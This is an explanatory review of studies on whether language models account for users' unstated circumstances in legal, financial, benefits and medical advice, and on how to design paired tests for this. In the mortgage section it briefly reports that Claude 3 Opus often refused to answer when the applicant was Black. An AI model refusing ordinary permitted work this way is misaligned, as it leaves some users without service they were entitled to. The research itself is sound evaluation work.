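In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as legal protections against discrimination, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. They then recorded which country's rules each reply used.

With no added instructions, 24% of the English replies used US rules and 51% of the Chinese replies used China's. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the share of English replies that used US rules tripled to 74.5%, while the share of Chinese replies that used China's rules barely changed, at 53.3%. A developer who asks for short, decisive answers in English may therefore get many more that apply US law without saying so.

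Migrants are most at risk from these assumptions. With no added instructions, only about 1% of the Chinese replies used US rules, so a Chinese speaker who rents in Los Angeles and doesn't mention the city would probably get China's rules or generalities. Real messages often contain clues that these bare topics lacked, such as a rent in dollars, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

Naming the place doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 legal problems from Reddit and asked three models from late 2024 to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models also had to cite a relevant law and summarize it, and two lawyers checked the summaries. The lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection, but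 24%, 37% and 46% of the responses, respectively, had major errors.

Housing questions in Sydney had an error rate of 78.7%. All 32 summaries that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, were wrong, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of smaller jurisdictions because less is written about it. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training data. They also didn't grade the advice, so a tenant could have received the right answer with the wrong law.

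Wang and Suresh tested how much weight models give to each place in the weighted sum. When the place is certain, the weights no longer matter, and Curran and colleagues tested how accurate models' answers are in that case.

### Facts that lawyers have already sorted

A typical legal test question presents the relevant facts in a sensible order, leaves out irrelevant ones, and states what stage the case has reached. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that preparing a case this way is a large part of a lawyer's job. Benchmarks built from such questions therefore measure how well a model reasons after an expert has selected and organized the facts. Their scores are an upper bound on how well the model would do for people who represent themselves. In the United States, at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in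 state courts each year. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

Fairly direct evidence supports the first of the argument's two premises, that laypeople present their cases differently from lawyers. US judges and court clerks reported in a survey that self-represented people often leave out important information or bury it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges rated laypeople's claims lower than lawyers' claims about the same facts, though some laypeople did unusually well.

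The second premise is that models do worse with this kind of input. Lou and Shin support it mostly with studies from outside law, which found that models overlook facts in the middle of long prompts, fill in missing information and lose accuracy when a prompt contains typos.

In their own experiment, Lou and Shin gave three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exams. They put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, or added irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But with only 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, and Lou and Shin say the experiment is far from definitive.

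Neither change makes a question much like the tenant's message. Few people misspell every second word, and a model can probably ignore scenery more easily than a landlord's rude text. More importantly, the experiment didn't remove any facts, so it didn't test how a model handles missing facts, which cause most of the problems in the tenant example.

Lou and Shin also predict that the gap between people with and without lawyers could widen as models improve. They cite a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they couldn't answer. If the same happens in law, a newer model might do better on exams but also be more likely to guess whether the tenant has a lease. Nobody has yet shown this with legal questions from laypeople.

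Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in their survey of the field, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. They point out that members of the public often describe their problems vaguely, while test data comes mainly from exams, case records and expert annotation. There are exceptions, and the survey lists one dataset of conversations from online legal advice forums.

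Curran and colleagues also started with stories that real people had posted, but rewrote each one as a neutral scenario of one or two sentences with a single question. Giving models both the original posts and the rewritten versions would be a simple way to measure how much the rewriting helps.

### Scoring whether the law supports an answer for this person

An answer can cite a real law and still be wrong for the person who asked. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a way to score this. They call a legal claim warranted if its source

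- exists
- supports the claim
- applies to this person's place and situation
- is current
- has the legal force that the answer gives it

In the main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and relevant, but its next part allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If the case had been against a private company, 30 days would be correct. The two cases form a should-change pair, but a program that checked only whether the citation was real would accept the same answer to both.

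The proposal also scores how a model handles missing facts. In one test question, similar to the tenant's, a landlord won't repair the heat and the user asks how many days they have to file a claim. Answering "Generally 30 days" fails because the deadline depends on where the user lives. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails, because the model could safely explain the usual steps. A good reply explains those steps and asks where the user lives and when they notified the landlord.

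Some errors do more harm than others, so each claim gets a weight:

weighted error = weight of unsupported claims / weight of all claims

Suppose a reply makes three background claims, each with a weight of 1, and one claim about a deadline with a weight of 5, and only the deadline is wrong. The unweighted error rate is 25%, but the weighted error rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the method on six questions with three answers each. They wrote all 18 answers themselves, so the pilot shows how the labels work but not how often models make these errors. They estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They also accept that the proposal would be less urgent if the new scores rarely changed how systems rank.

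The method works only if the experts know which facts to look for. If none of them thinks of lodgers, a reply that assumes the man is a tenant will pass.

### Custody and sentencing

Most fairness experiments in law use should-stay pairs. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models to apply Czech law to an invented divorce and divide the children's time between the parents. One parent also had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were named either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

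Parent2 has the same role in the story as Eve, including parental leave and a lower income, so the fairest comparisons are Eve with Parent2 and Adam with Parent1. The table gives the average share of time for the parent with the problem:

| Model | Eve | Parent2 | Adam | Parent1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 35.4% | 31.8% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.9% | 34.5% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
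| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 30.2% | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.7% | 41.6% | 37.7% | 38.5% |

Using names instead of labels moved the result in Eve's favour, relative to Adam, by about 15 percentage points for Claude and 5 for GPT-5 nano and Gemini. It made almost no difference for Llama. The researchers call these results preliminary and didn't test them for statistical significance.

Claude's result also needs checking. When the parent was violent towards their partner, Claude gave Parent2 30.0% of the time and Eve 67.9%. When the parent tightly controlled the children's social contacts, the figures were 38.4% and 60.0%. Subtracting Eve's figures from 100 gives 32.1% and 40.0%, which are close to Parent2's, possibly because some of the recorded figures are Adam's share instead of Eve's. The researchers generally didn't keep the full text of successful answers, so this would be hard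 to check without running the experiment again.

Even a real preference for Eve might partly reflect what Czech courts do. The law is gender-neutral, but in 2024 mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases. That figure could help a model predict a court's decision, but it doesn't show what the law requires. A father who doesn't know whether the model is predicting the decision or describing the law might settle for less custody time than he could have won.

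The models did respond to facts that matter. Across all four models, Adam's average share was 48.1% when he had hidden a large debt and 2.6% when he had repeatedly hurt the children. The study doesn't establish the correct share for either case, so it can't show whether the models adjusted by the right amount.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on criminal sentencing in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial online, which produced 177,100 versions for 16 models to judge. They left out cases in which a detail could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

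They found bias across the models, especially in response to demographic details. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models that predicted human judges' sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, perhaps because those sentences contain some of the same biases. If so, training a model to predict sentences better could make it less fair.

### Immigration, asylum and inheritance

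Immigration law depends heavily on personal circumstances. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) tested whether models could match people to the right residence permit. The models made errors even when they had the relevant legal texts, so missing information can't be the only cause. The benchmark has only 52 profiles, too few to show which kinds of people the models serve worst.

The Canadian study *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) gives a real example of an unstated default. It used a model to sort refugee decisions, including by whether the person had made their claim in time. In 11 decisions, most of which gave an entry date but no claim date, the model answered "timely" where the author would have answered "unclear". The author accepted this as a defensible inference, and it did no harm in a study of past decisions. But the same assumption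 could be disastrous in advice to someone who has been in the country for 11 months and hasn't applied yet.

Inheritance questions test whether a model can keep track of an unusual family. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) examined 142 questions that every weak model had answered incorrectly. Typical errors included misidentifying relatives and ignoring debts, bequests or the order in which people died. Gemini missed only 13 of the 142, so a stronger model can avoid most of these errors when the question states all the facts, but someone asking about their own family might not think to mention who died first.

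There is very little direct evidence on how models handle rare legal circumstances. None of these studies changes a single fact, such as whether a tenant has a written lease, and checks whether the advice changes correctly. Tests of tribal or customary law are hard to find, if any exist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, notes that almost all the evidence on reliability concerns US law in English. Researchers have barely tested models on ordinary legal questions from much of the world, let alone unusual ones.

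### How people check the advice

Laypeople can tell whether legal advice is well written much more easily than whether it is correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised their style and language, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, even with access to earlier cases.

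Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. About 17% described checking the advice independently, for example with a professional, an official source or another model. In 30 threads, the poster asked other Reddit users for feedback while it could still affect the decision. Most posts mentioned neither, though some people may have checked without saying so.

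About one in ten posts described comparing several models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a similar check, and Curran and colleagues provide some support for it. Responses that a model repeated word for word across ten tries were less likely to contain errors. But neither check will catch an assumption that every answer shares. If three chatbots all give the tenant answers based on a written lease he doesn't have, the matching answers will only make him more confident in them.

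The quality of the feedback people get from others depends on where they ask. In legal forums, 66% of comments discussed the substance of the problem, compared with only 11% in technology forums, which produced most of the comments.

Some posts describe serious mistakes. One person facing eviction reported that ChatGPT had made an error about an uncommon circumstance by counting caregiver grants as income. Another reported nearly failing to deliver legal papers to a defendant because the model had invented a court's address.

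Even so, users report far more good outcomes than bad ones in their posts. Owens and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 20 to 1, although their breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 to 5, or 11 to 1. Both ratios come from users' accounts, not court records, and people may be more likely to post about a success. Some letters also seem to work because they look as if a lawyer wrote them. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving such a letter, which helped the tenant but doesn't show that the letter was legally correct. When the opponent was an individual, people reported good outcomes in 50% of disputes if the opponent had no lawyer and 26% if the opponent had one.

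The most harmful errors may never appear in posts like these. If the man with the broken heating moves out on Sunday because he has no lease to check, he may never learn that he could have stayed.

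## Financial tasks: advice and lending for people with uncommon finances

Ordinary financial advice is written for people with a steady wage, a bank account and one household to support. "Save 10% of your income every month" suits someone who earns about the same each month, but not a farm worker who earns most of the year's income in one season. Comparing loan rates helps people with a credit file, the record of past borrowing that lenders check, but recent migrants and people who have always paid cash may have almost nothing on file. Budget templates rarely have a line for money sent to a parent in another country. Tips about tax-favoured pensions are little use to someone with no employer and too little income to owe tax.

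Some people even lose money by saving, because certain benefits stop when a recipient's savings pass a limit.

### A worker who would lose a benefit by saving

In a constructed example with invented amounts, a woman cleans homes and offices. She earns $2,200 in a good month and $1,000 in a poor one, and half her months are good, so she averages $1,600. She also gets a benefit of $300 a month, which stops if her savings exceed $3,000. She spends $1,500 a month at home and sends $240 to her mother abroad. In an average month she has

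1,600 + 300 − 1,500 − 240 = $160 left

She asks a chatbot how to become more secure. It suggests saving 10% of her income and building an emergency fund of six months' essential expenses. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) includes GPT-4o replies with both suggestions. The advice looks affordable, since 10% of her average earnings equals the $160 she has left.

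Her target would be 6 × 1,500 = $9,000, three times the limit. If good and poor months alternate, she passes $3,000 in the 17th month and the benefit stops. Her average month then looks like this:

1,600 − 1,500 − 240 = −$140

Her savings now shrink, so she can't reach $9,000. Each month without the benefit costs her $300, almost two months' worth of saving, and she may have to apply again to get it back.

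A chatbot could make the budget balance by treating the money for her mother as optional. She could then save $100 a month without the benefit, and her savings would grow from $3,000 to $9,000 in 60 months. In that time she would give up $18,000 in benefits to save $6,000, and her mother would go without $14,400.

A reserve of about $2,600 would be better. A poor month leaves her $440 short, so this would cover nearly six poor months in a row, and she would keep the benefit. She would need to find out when the benefit office counts savings, because one good month could push her over the limit. She could use extra money to pay off debts or, if she qualifies, put it in an account that the rules don't count. The smaller reserve is a compromise, since it would last less than two months if all her work stopped.

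A current model can easily do this arithmetic, but it first has to ask whether she receives any benefits and how low her income falls.

### What GPT-4o assumed about people in India

Mahajan's dataset, from October 2026, shows how one model fills such gaps. It contains 31,734 replies from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to invented people in India who all make the same request for financial advice. The first set of 1,404 profiles varies gender, age (from 18 to 70), education, employment and urban or rural residence. A second set of 7,020 adds caste. A third set of 23,310 covers 777 districts and varies gender, education and employment, but everyone in it is 25. Some profiles leave a detail such as education unspecified.

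The model had to give advice and estimate each person's income, savings and wealth before and after following it. The profiles contain no amounts of money, so even the starting figures are guesses. These are the averages for the first set, in thousands of rupees:

| Estimate | Women | Men | Men's figure relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before advice | 14.2 | 16.8 | +17.8% |
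| Savings before advice | 22.8 | 38.6 | +69.0% |
| Wealth before advice | 128.3 | 209.3 | +63.1% |
| Monthly income after advice | 22.3 | 27.8 | +24.5% |
| Savings after advice | 46.4 | 67.4 | +45.0% |
| Wealth after advice | 194.9 | 291.8 | +49.7% |

Mahajan's main measure, total resources, was 60.1% higher for men before the advice and 46.8% higher after it. The measure is odd because it adds one month's income to wealth and savings, and savings are normally part of wealth.

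The averages also depend heavily on older profiles with large fortunes. The median starting wealth was 20,000 rupees for both women and men. At age 70, men's starting resources were 54.2% higher than women's, but at 25 they were 3.6% lower.

One of the paper's main conclusions is that the model relies less on gender when it knows where someone lives. Mahajan infers this from the starting gap, which was only 2.5% in the set with districts. Age is the simpler explanation, because everyone in that set is 25, and 25-year-olds had no gap in men's favour even without a district. The paper also gives two different averages for women's starting wealth in the district set, 8,240 and 12,000 rupees, so its figures need some care.

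The gap in projected income is more convincing. Among 25-year-olds in the first set, men and women started with almost the same income, yet the model projected 12.3% higher income for men after they followed its advice. With districts, a gap of 7.5% before the advice grew to 19.4% after it.

Caste also changed the estimates. Estimated total resources after the advice were 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category, which covers people outside India's official lists of disadvantaged groups. The gap was about 114,000 rupees for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 for Scheduled Tribes. When a profile didn't mention caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category. The model's default person therefore seems to be relatively well off, which could make its advice worse for poorer users who say little about themselves.

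### Whether different advice is a mistake

A lower guess about someone's wealth can be an accurate prediction. Mahajan found that the model's estimates for Indian states correlated at 0.8 or more with GDP per person, so they partly reflect real economic differences between the states. An older woman in India may well have less money than a man of the same age. But she knows how much she has, so the model should ask her before basing advice on an average.

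Some differences in the advice may be appropriate. The replies mentioned government schemes to 34% of people in the General category, 71% of those in Scheduled Castes and 74% of those in Scheduled Tribes. India reserves some schemes for the latter two groups, and omitting those schemes for the sake of equal treatment would be a disservice. But showing that the advice fits would require checking whether each person qualified for the schemes in the reply.

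Career advice that follows a stereotype is harder to defend. In one pair, the reply to the man suggested digital marketing, coding or data analysis, while the reply to the woman suggested basic literacy, numeracy and digital skills. A reply to another woman suggested tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts. In a different pair, the recommended emergency fund was six months' expenses for the man and three for the woman. But another man was also told to save three months' expenses, so a few examples can't establish a pattern.

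To measure the pattern, Mahajan had a language model compare the replies to matched women and men. It flagged bias in 94% to 98% of the pairs for every level of education, type of employment and location in the first set. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of its judgments in 200 random cases. If those cases were typical, though, a program that always answered "biased" would have agreed with the reviewers in about 94% of them or more. The model did make some distinctions, since it flagged only 73.4% of pairs for employed postgraduates in the district set.

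More seriously, the study has no control in which the judge compares two replies to the same profile. A model can give somewhat different advice each time it answers, and the judge might call those differences biased too. If the judge flagged 80% of such pairs, gender would explain far less than the headline rate suggests.

The smallest groups contain only 13 pairs, one for each age. A result of 11 flagged pairs out of 13, or 84.6%, is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 98%, so these results can't show which combinations of education, work and location receive the most biased advice.

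Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, measured a numerical outcome, so they didn't need a judge. They gave 33 models prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, or $180 less of a $10,000 investment. The gap was smaller when the prompt gave more information about the investor, which suggests that the models had partly used gender to fill in missing facts. Missing information does less to justify the part of the gap that remained.

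### Mortgage decisions by race and credit score

In the best-known lending experiments, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, with the applicant either Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Versions that differ only in race are should-stay pairs, while versions that differ only in credit score work roughly like should-change pairs, because a riskier borrower can expect a higher rate.

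The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and recommended rates 0.35 points higher. Raising the credit score by 61 points, one standard deviation, increased approvals by 4.3 points. Being listed as Black therefore had the same effect on approval as losing about 120 points of credit score:

8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120

The gaps were larger for applicants with weaker credit. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and a loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a matching white applicant. Higher risk doesn't appear to justify the difference, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of real loans fell behind on payments at similar rates.

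Lenders wouldn't normally tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also used names and cities as implicit cues:

| How the prompt signalled race | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 pp | 0.35 pp |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No significant gap | 0.14 pp |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 pp | 0.10 pp |
| City with a larger or smaller Black population | No significant gap | 0.06 pp |

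All eight models in the study recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants when the prompt stated their race, but not all of the models approved fewer loans for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer when the applicant was Black.

Later tests don't show a consistent penalty. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave three small open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. They found no racial gap in approvals, although the models' internal activity still distinguished Black names from white ones. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias from names in lending, but they found that models favoured the applicant at the top of a list. That effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured, so a lender who asked a model to rank applicants would need to shuffle them.

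Stating an applicant's ethnicity can still affect loan decisions, and the effect may now favour minority applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants' loans about 6 percentage points more often in 1,490 comparisons. The model mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of its written reasoning. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and requested $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model questioned the income for one ethnicity but not the other.

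Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average gap, so *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) counts every application for which the recommended rate changes with the applicant's stated race.

None of these later studies gave the original prompts to today's strongest models, so they don't show how much the 2024 gaps have changed. They also provide little evidence about uncommon finances. The mortgage prompts list one income and one credit score, but the cleaner in the example doesn't have one reliable monthly income. Someone with no credit history couldn't appear in the 2024 experiment.

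### Benefits and tax rules

Benefit rules cover savings, irregular work and unusual households. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income families in the United States buy food. It has 459 questions, each with about seven criteria that SNAP experts have checked. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.9%.

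The share of people who would get a fully correct answer could be well below 77%. If a model met each of seven criteria 77% of the time, independently, only about 16% of its answers would meet all seven. The true figure should be higher because mistakes probably cluster in the harder questions, but someone could still lose their benefit because of a single missed criterion.

In an earlier round of tests, models averaged 28.2% when they had to give one reply without a web search. Web search alone raised the average to 32.7%, and a conversation with a simulated client alone raised it to 52.7%. With both, models averaged 58.4%. Vals AI concludes that models do better when they can ask follow-up questions, as a caseworker would.

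The published sample conversation suggests a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain. The simulated client's notes include points a good answer should cover, such as a warning about building up a large balance, and the client asks the follow-up questions. A real client may not know what to ask. The cleaner, for example, wouldn't ask about a savings limit she had never heard of.

Models averaged 66.1% on questions about savings and other resources, 54.8% on income, and 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status. The experts found that models had trouble combining several rules or calculating deductions for self-employed people. Some of these results rest on very few questions, and the model that graded the answers matched experts' judgments on only 80.6% of criteria, so small score differences mean little.

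Government offices make many mistakes too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites a 44% error rate among SNAP denials. This rate can't be compared directly with the models' scores because it covers only denials. A fair comparison would give models and caseworkers the same cases.

A model's errors on tax returns can be concentrated in particular circumstances. In a 2026 test by Columbia University's DAPLab, the best-performing model, Claude Opus 5.5, filled in every key field correctly in 64.0% of returns. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. Its overall score would therefore understate the risk for people with large medical bills.

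One way to reduce such errors is to have ordinary software apply the rules. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for organisations that support people with mental health problems, uses GPT-4 to extract a person's age, monthly income and total savings. Fixed formulas then assess whether the person qualifies for benefits. In the cleaner's case, a formula would reliably detect savings above $3,000. But it would still need the right monthly income, and $1,000, $1,600 and $2,200 could all seem reasonable depending on when she asked.

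*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests whether wording that signals a person's identity changes a model's answers to 100 questions about benefits eligibility. Like a name audit, it can't detect a wrong answer that everyone receives. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests how well models calculate taxes and benefits without tools for households sampled from survey data. A sample of 100 households would include few with any given rare circumstance.

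There is the least evidence about people with little credit history, informal workers, and disabled people whose benefits limit how much they can save. None of these tests checks whether the advice changes correctly between two people who differ only in one of those respects. Vals AI's test set comes closest to the cleaner's problem, but it has only nine questions about savings and other resources, and four about disability.

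## How to test reasoning about circumstances

Medical researchers were testing doctors for contextual errors years before anyone asked a chatbot about insulin. Most of their design works for models too.

### The experiment with actors

Between April 2007 and April 2009, actors posing as patients made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee (Moyer, 2010). The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors, and each actor came with invented medical records and insurance details (Medical Xpress, 2010).

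The physician Saul Weiner led the experiment. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) describes four cases. In every visit the actor gave two hints, one about a medical problem and one about the patient's life. In UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because she has lost her insurance and can't afford the medicine. Raising the dose looks like the right treatment but won't help her.

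The hints stayed the same across versions of a case. The versions differed in what the actor revealed if the doctor followed up, which could be nothing important, a medical complication, a complicating circumstance, or both:

| What lay behind the hints | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A complicating circumstance | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

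Doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about circumstances. Asking was usually necessary to avoid an error, but it often wasn't enough. In *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a smaller study of 54 clinicians, every medical error came from failing to obtain the key information, but 56% of the contextual errors came from failing to use it. Models also failed to use information they had when they recognized a user's country but still chose the wrong unit.

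The 22% comes from only four cases, and the researchers designed every visit to make an error possible, so it is not an everyday success rate. A later study, *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), suggests that the errors matter to real patients. Patients at two clinics for US veterans secretly recorded their visits to trainee doctors who had agreed to this. When the doctor adapted the plan to the patient's circumstances, the original problem improved in 71% of cases, compared with 46% when the doctor didn't. The study was not randomized, so part of the gap may exist because some circumstances are easier both to plan around and to recover from.

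### The closest test with models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2010 experiment with language models. In the nearest equivalent, *MedConceal* (2026), Han, Chan and colleagues turned 300 online health discussions into simulated patients. Each patient hides one or more concerns until the other speaker draws them out. Some concerns are fears or misconceptions, and others are practical, such as the cost of treatment or the journey to a clinic.

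The researchers gave the same case summaries to 159 clinicians and five models. One task was to address the patient's main concern and guide them towards a suitable plan. The clinicians succeeded in 42.7% of cases, in conversations that averaged about eight turns. With eight turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 29.3% and GPT-5.2 in 7.7%. Doctor-R1, a model trained to question patients, succeeded in 15.0% with eight turns and matched the clinicians' 42.7% with up to twenty.

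Doctor-R1 succeeded with different patients, though. In the 65 cases that only the clinicians solved, 89.4% of its turns offered reassurance or instructions and 0.8% asked about concerns. One of these patients had a knee injury and lived on a remote island. The clinician asked about cost and travel, then suggested a remote appointment. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopaedic evaluation from the start, and its conversation never revealed that the patient would have trouble getting to one. It failed in these cases even though an automated evaluator rated 75.9% of its turns as moderately or strongly empathetic, compared with 23.4% of the clinicians' turns.

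Every patient in MedConceal hides a concern, whereas the actor experiment included visits in which the hints led nowhere. A model that treated every patient as facing hardship might therefore do well on MedConceal. The simulator also withholds a concern if a question names one of the benchmark's categories too directly. This stops models from running through a checklist, but it could penalize "Is money a problem?", a reasonable question for a doctor to ask. Han and colleagues call for further studies with actors or with concerns that real patients have confirmed.

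### Choosing circumstances and writing the pairs

Building a test starts with finding circumstances that change the right answer. *On paper it was a surgical success* (Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 12 kinds of patient context developed from Weiner's work. Six are circumstances: access to care, competing responsibilities, social support, finances, environment and resources. The other six are behaviours and attitudes, such as how a patient feels about the illness. A legal test would need other categories, such as immigration status and the stage of a dispute.

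A test writer can use a list like this to remember that housing matters, but it doesn't contain the details. Someone who has lived in a car knows where the cool spots are in July, what they could carry all day, and what they would leave out of a message to a stranger. They can judge whether advice would work in practice, as the community workers did in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, while a doctor or lawyer judges whether it is safe and correct.

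Experts can also confuse circumstances with preferences. Modderkolk and colleagues asked 18 Dutch hospital specialists for examples of patient context, and 11 of the 45 cases were about what the patient wanted, such as not being resuscitated. Patients usually know that their wishes matter and can state them, but they may not know that their housing is relevant. A test of reasoning about circumstances therefore has to include facts that the user mentions only in passing or not at all.

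The next step is to put each circumstance into two questions, one where it matters and one where it doesn't:

| Question | Detail that differs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| How do I store a month's insulin? | Has a kitchen, or lives in a car | Different |
| What does HbA1c mean? | Has a kitchen, or lives in a car | Same |
| How large should my emergency fund be? | No benefits, or a benefit that stops when savings pass $3,000 | Different |
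| What is compound interest? | No benefits, or a benefit that stops when savings pass $3,000 | Same |

Using the same detail in both kinds of pair prevents a shortcut. If living in a car came up only in pairs where the answer should change, a model could pass by changing its answer whenever someone mentioned it.

The test also needs cases in which a warning sign is a false alarm. In a 2013 study, Weiner and colleagues counted 548 warning signs, such as missed appointments or unfilled prescriptions, but confirmed a relevant circumstance behind only 208 of them (38%). Doctors hadn't followed up every sign, so the true share may be higher. Still, someone who has missed two appointments may have just forgotten them, and a model that responds with advice about homeless shelters has made the second of the two errors.

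### Fixing the right answer in advance

The writers should agree on the right answer before they read any replies, because a fluent reply can persuade them even when it is wrong. For the study of 54 clinicians, a separate group of 16 physicians first agreed on what would count as an error in each case. In the 2013 study, where nobody could script the visits, each coder wrote down a good question for the doctor to ask before listening for something close to it. If the patient revealed a relevant circumstance, the coder also wrote down a good response before listening to the doctor's.

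A recent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, also set the correct answers in advance. TechBriefly (2026) reports that three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide the correct urgency for 60 cases. The researchers then ran each case under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and access to insurance. The tool failed to direct users to emergency care in more than half of the serious cases. Because each case had only one correct urgency, all the comparisons between conditions are should-stay comparisons, so they can't show whether the tool helps an uninsured person find care they can afford.

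The writers should also record the reason for each answer. For the insulin question, the reason is that the woman has no refrigerator and a parked car gets too hot. A reply could suggest a smaller supply of insulin because "homeless people are unreliable with medicine". The suggestion is useful, but the reasoning is a stereotype and will probably lead to bad advice on the next question. If the experts can't agree on an answer, they should accept several answers or drop the pair. Otherwise a low score may only show that the model disagrees with whoever wrote the test.

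### Neutral controls

A changed answer doesn't prove that the circumstance caused the change. Three controls help to rule out other causes:

- The same message, sent twice. If the advice differs in 10% of identical pairs, a 12% rate in should-stay pairs is little evidence of bias.
- An irrelevant detail in similar words, such as "My brother has been restoring an old car since the spring". If this changes the storage advice, the model is reacting to the word "car".
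- A version that doesn't mention housing at all.

The third control addresses a problem with tests that fill a slot in a fixed sentence. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) had models classify sentences such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" as positive, neutral or negative, with different races filled in. Across three sets of sentences, many models were more likely to misclassify positive or neutral sentences as negative when the person was White, and often when the person was African American.

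Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default, and doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. English text often specifies that a cartoonist is Black but seldom that one is White, so the models may be reacting to how unusual the phrase "a White cartoonist" is. Testing this conjecture properly would probably require training a model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race consistently. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and many were old.

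The same problem could easily affect tests of circumstances. Hardly anyone who asks about insulin adds "I live in a flat with a refrigerator", so a model might treat that sentence as a clue. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing marked and unmarked versions, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO". In the insulin test, the version that mentions a refrigerator should get the same advice as the version that doesn't mention housing. If it doesn't, the unusual wording may be affecting the results. Using real people's messages would avoid much of this problem, but they are harder to match.

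### Varying the strength of the cue

Giving the model the same circumstance in increasingly explicit forms can show where its reasoning breaks down:

| What the message says | Likely problem if the model fails here but passes the next version |
|---|---|
| "I shower at the gym and park somewhere different each night" | It didn't infer that she lives in her car |
| "I live in my car" | It didn't work out what this means for storage |
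| "I live in my car, so I have no refrigerator, and it gets hot in here" | (There is no next version, but a failure here suggests that it doesn't know a workable alternative) |

Different cues for the same identity can shift a model's answers in different ways, so each level needs several cues.

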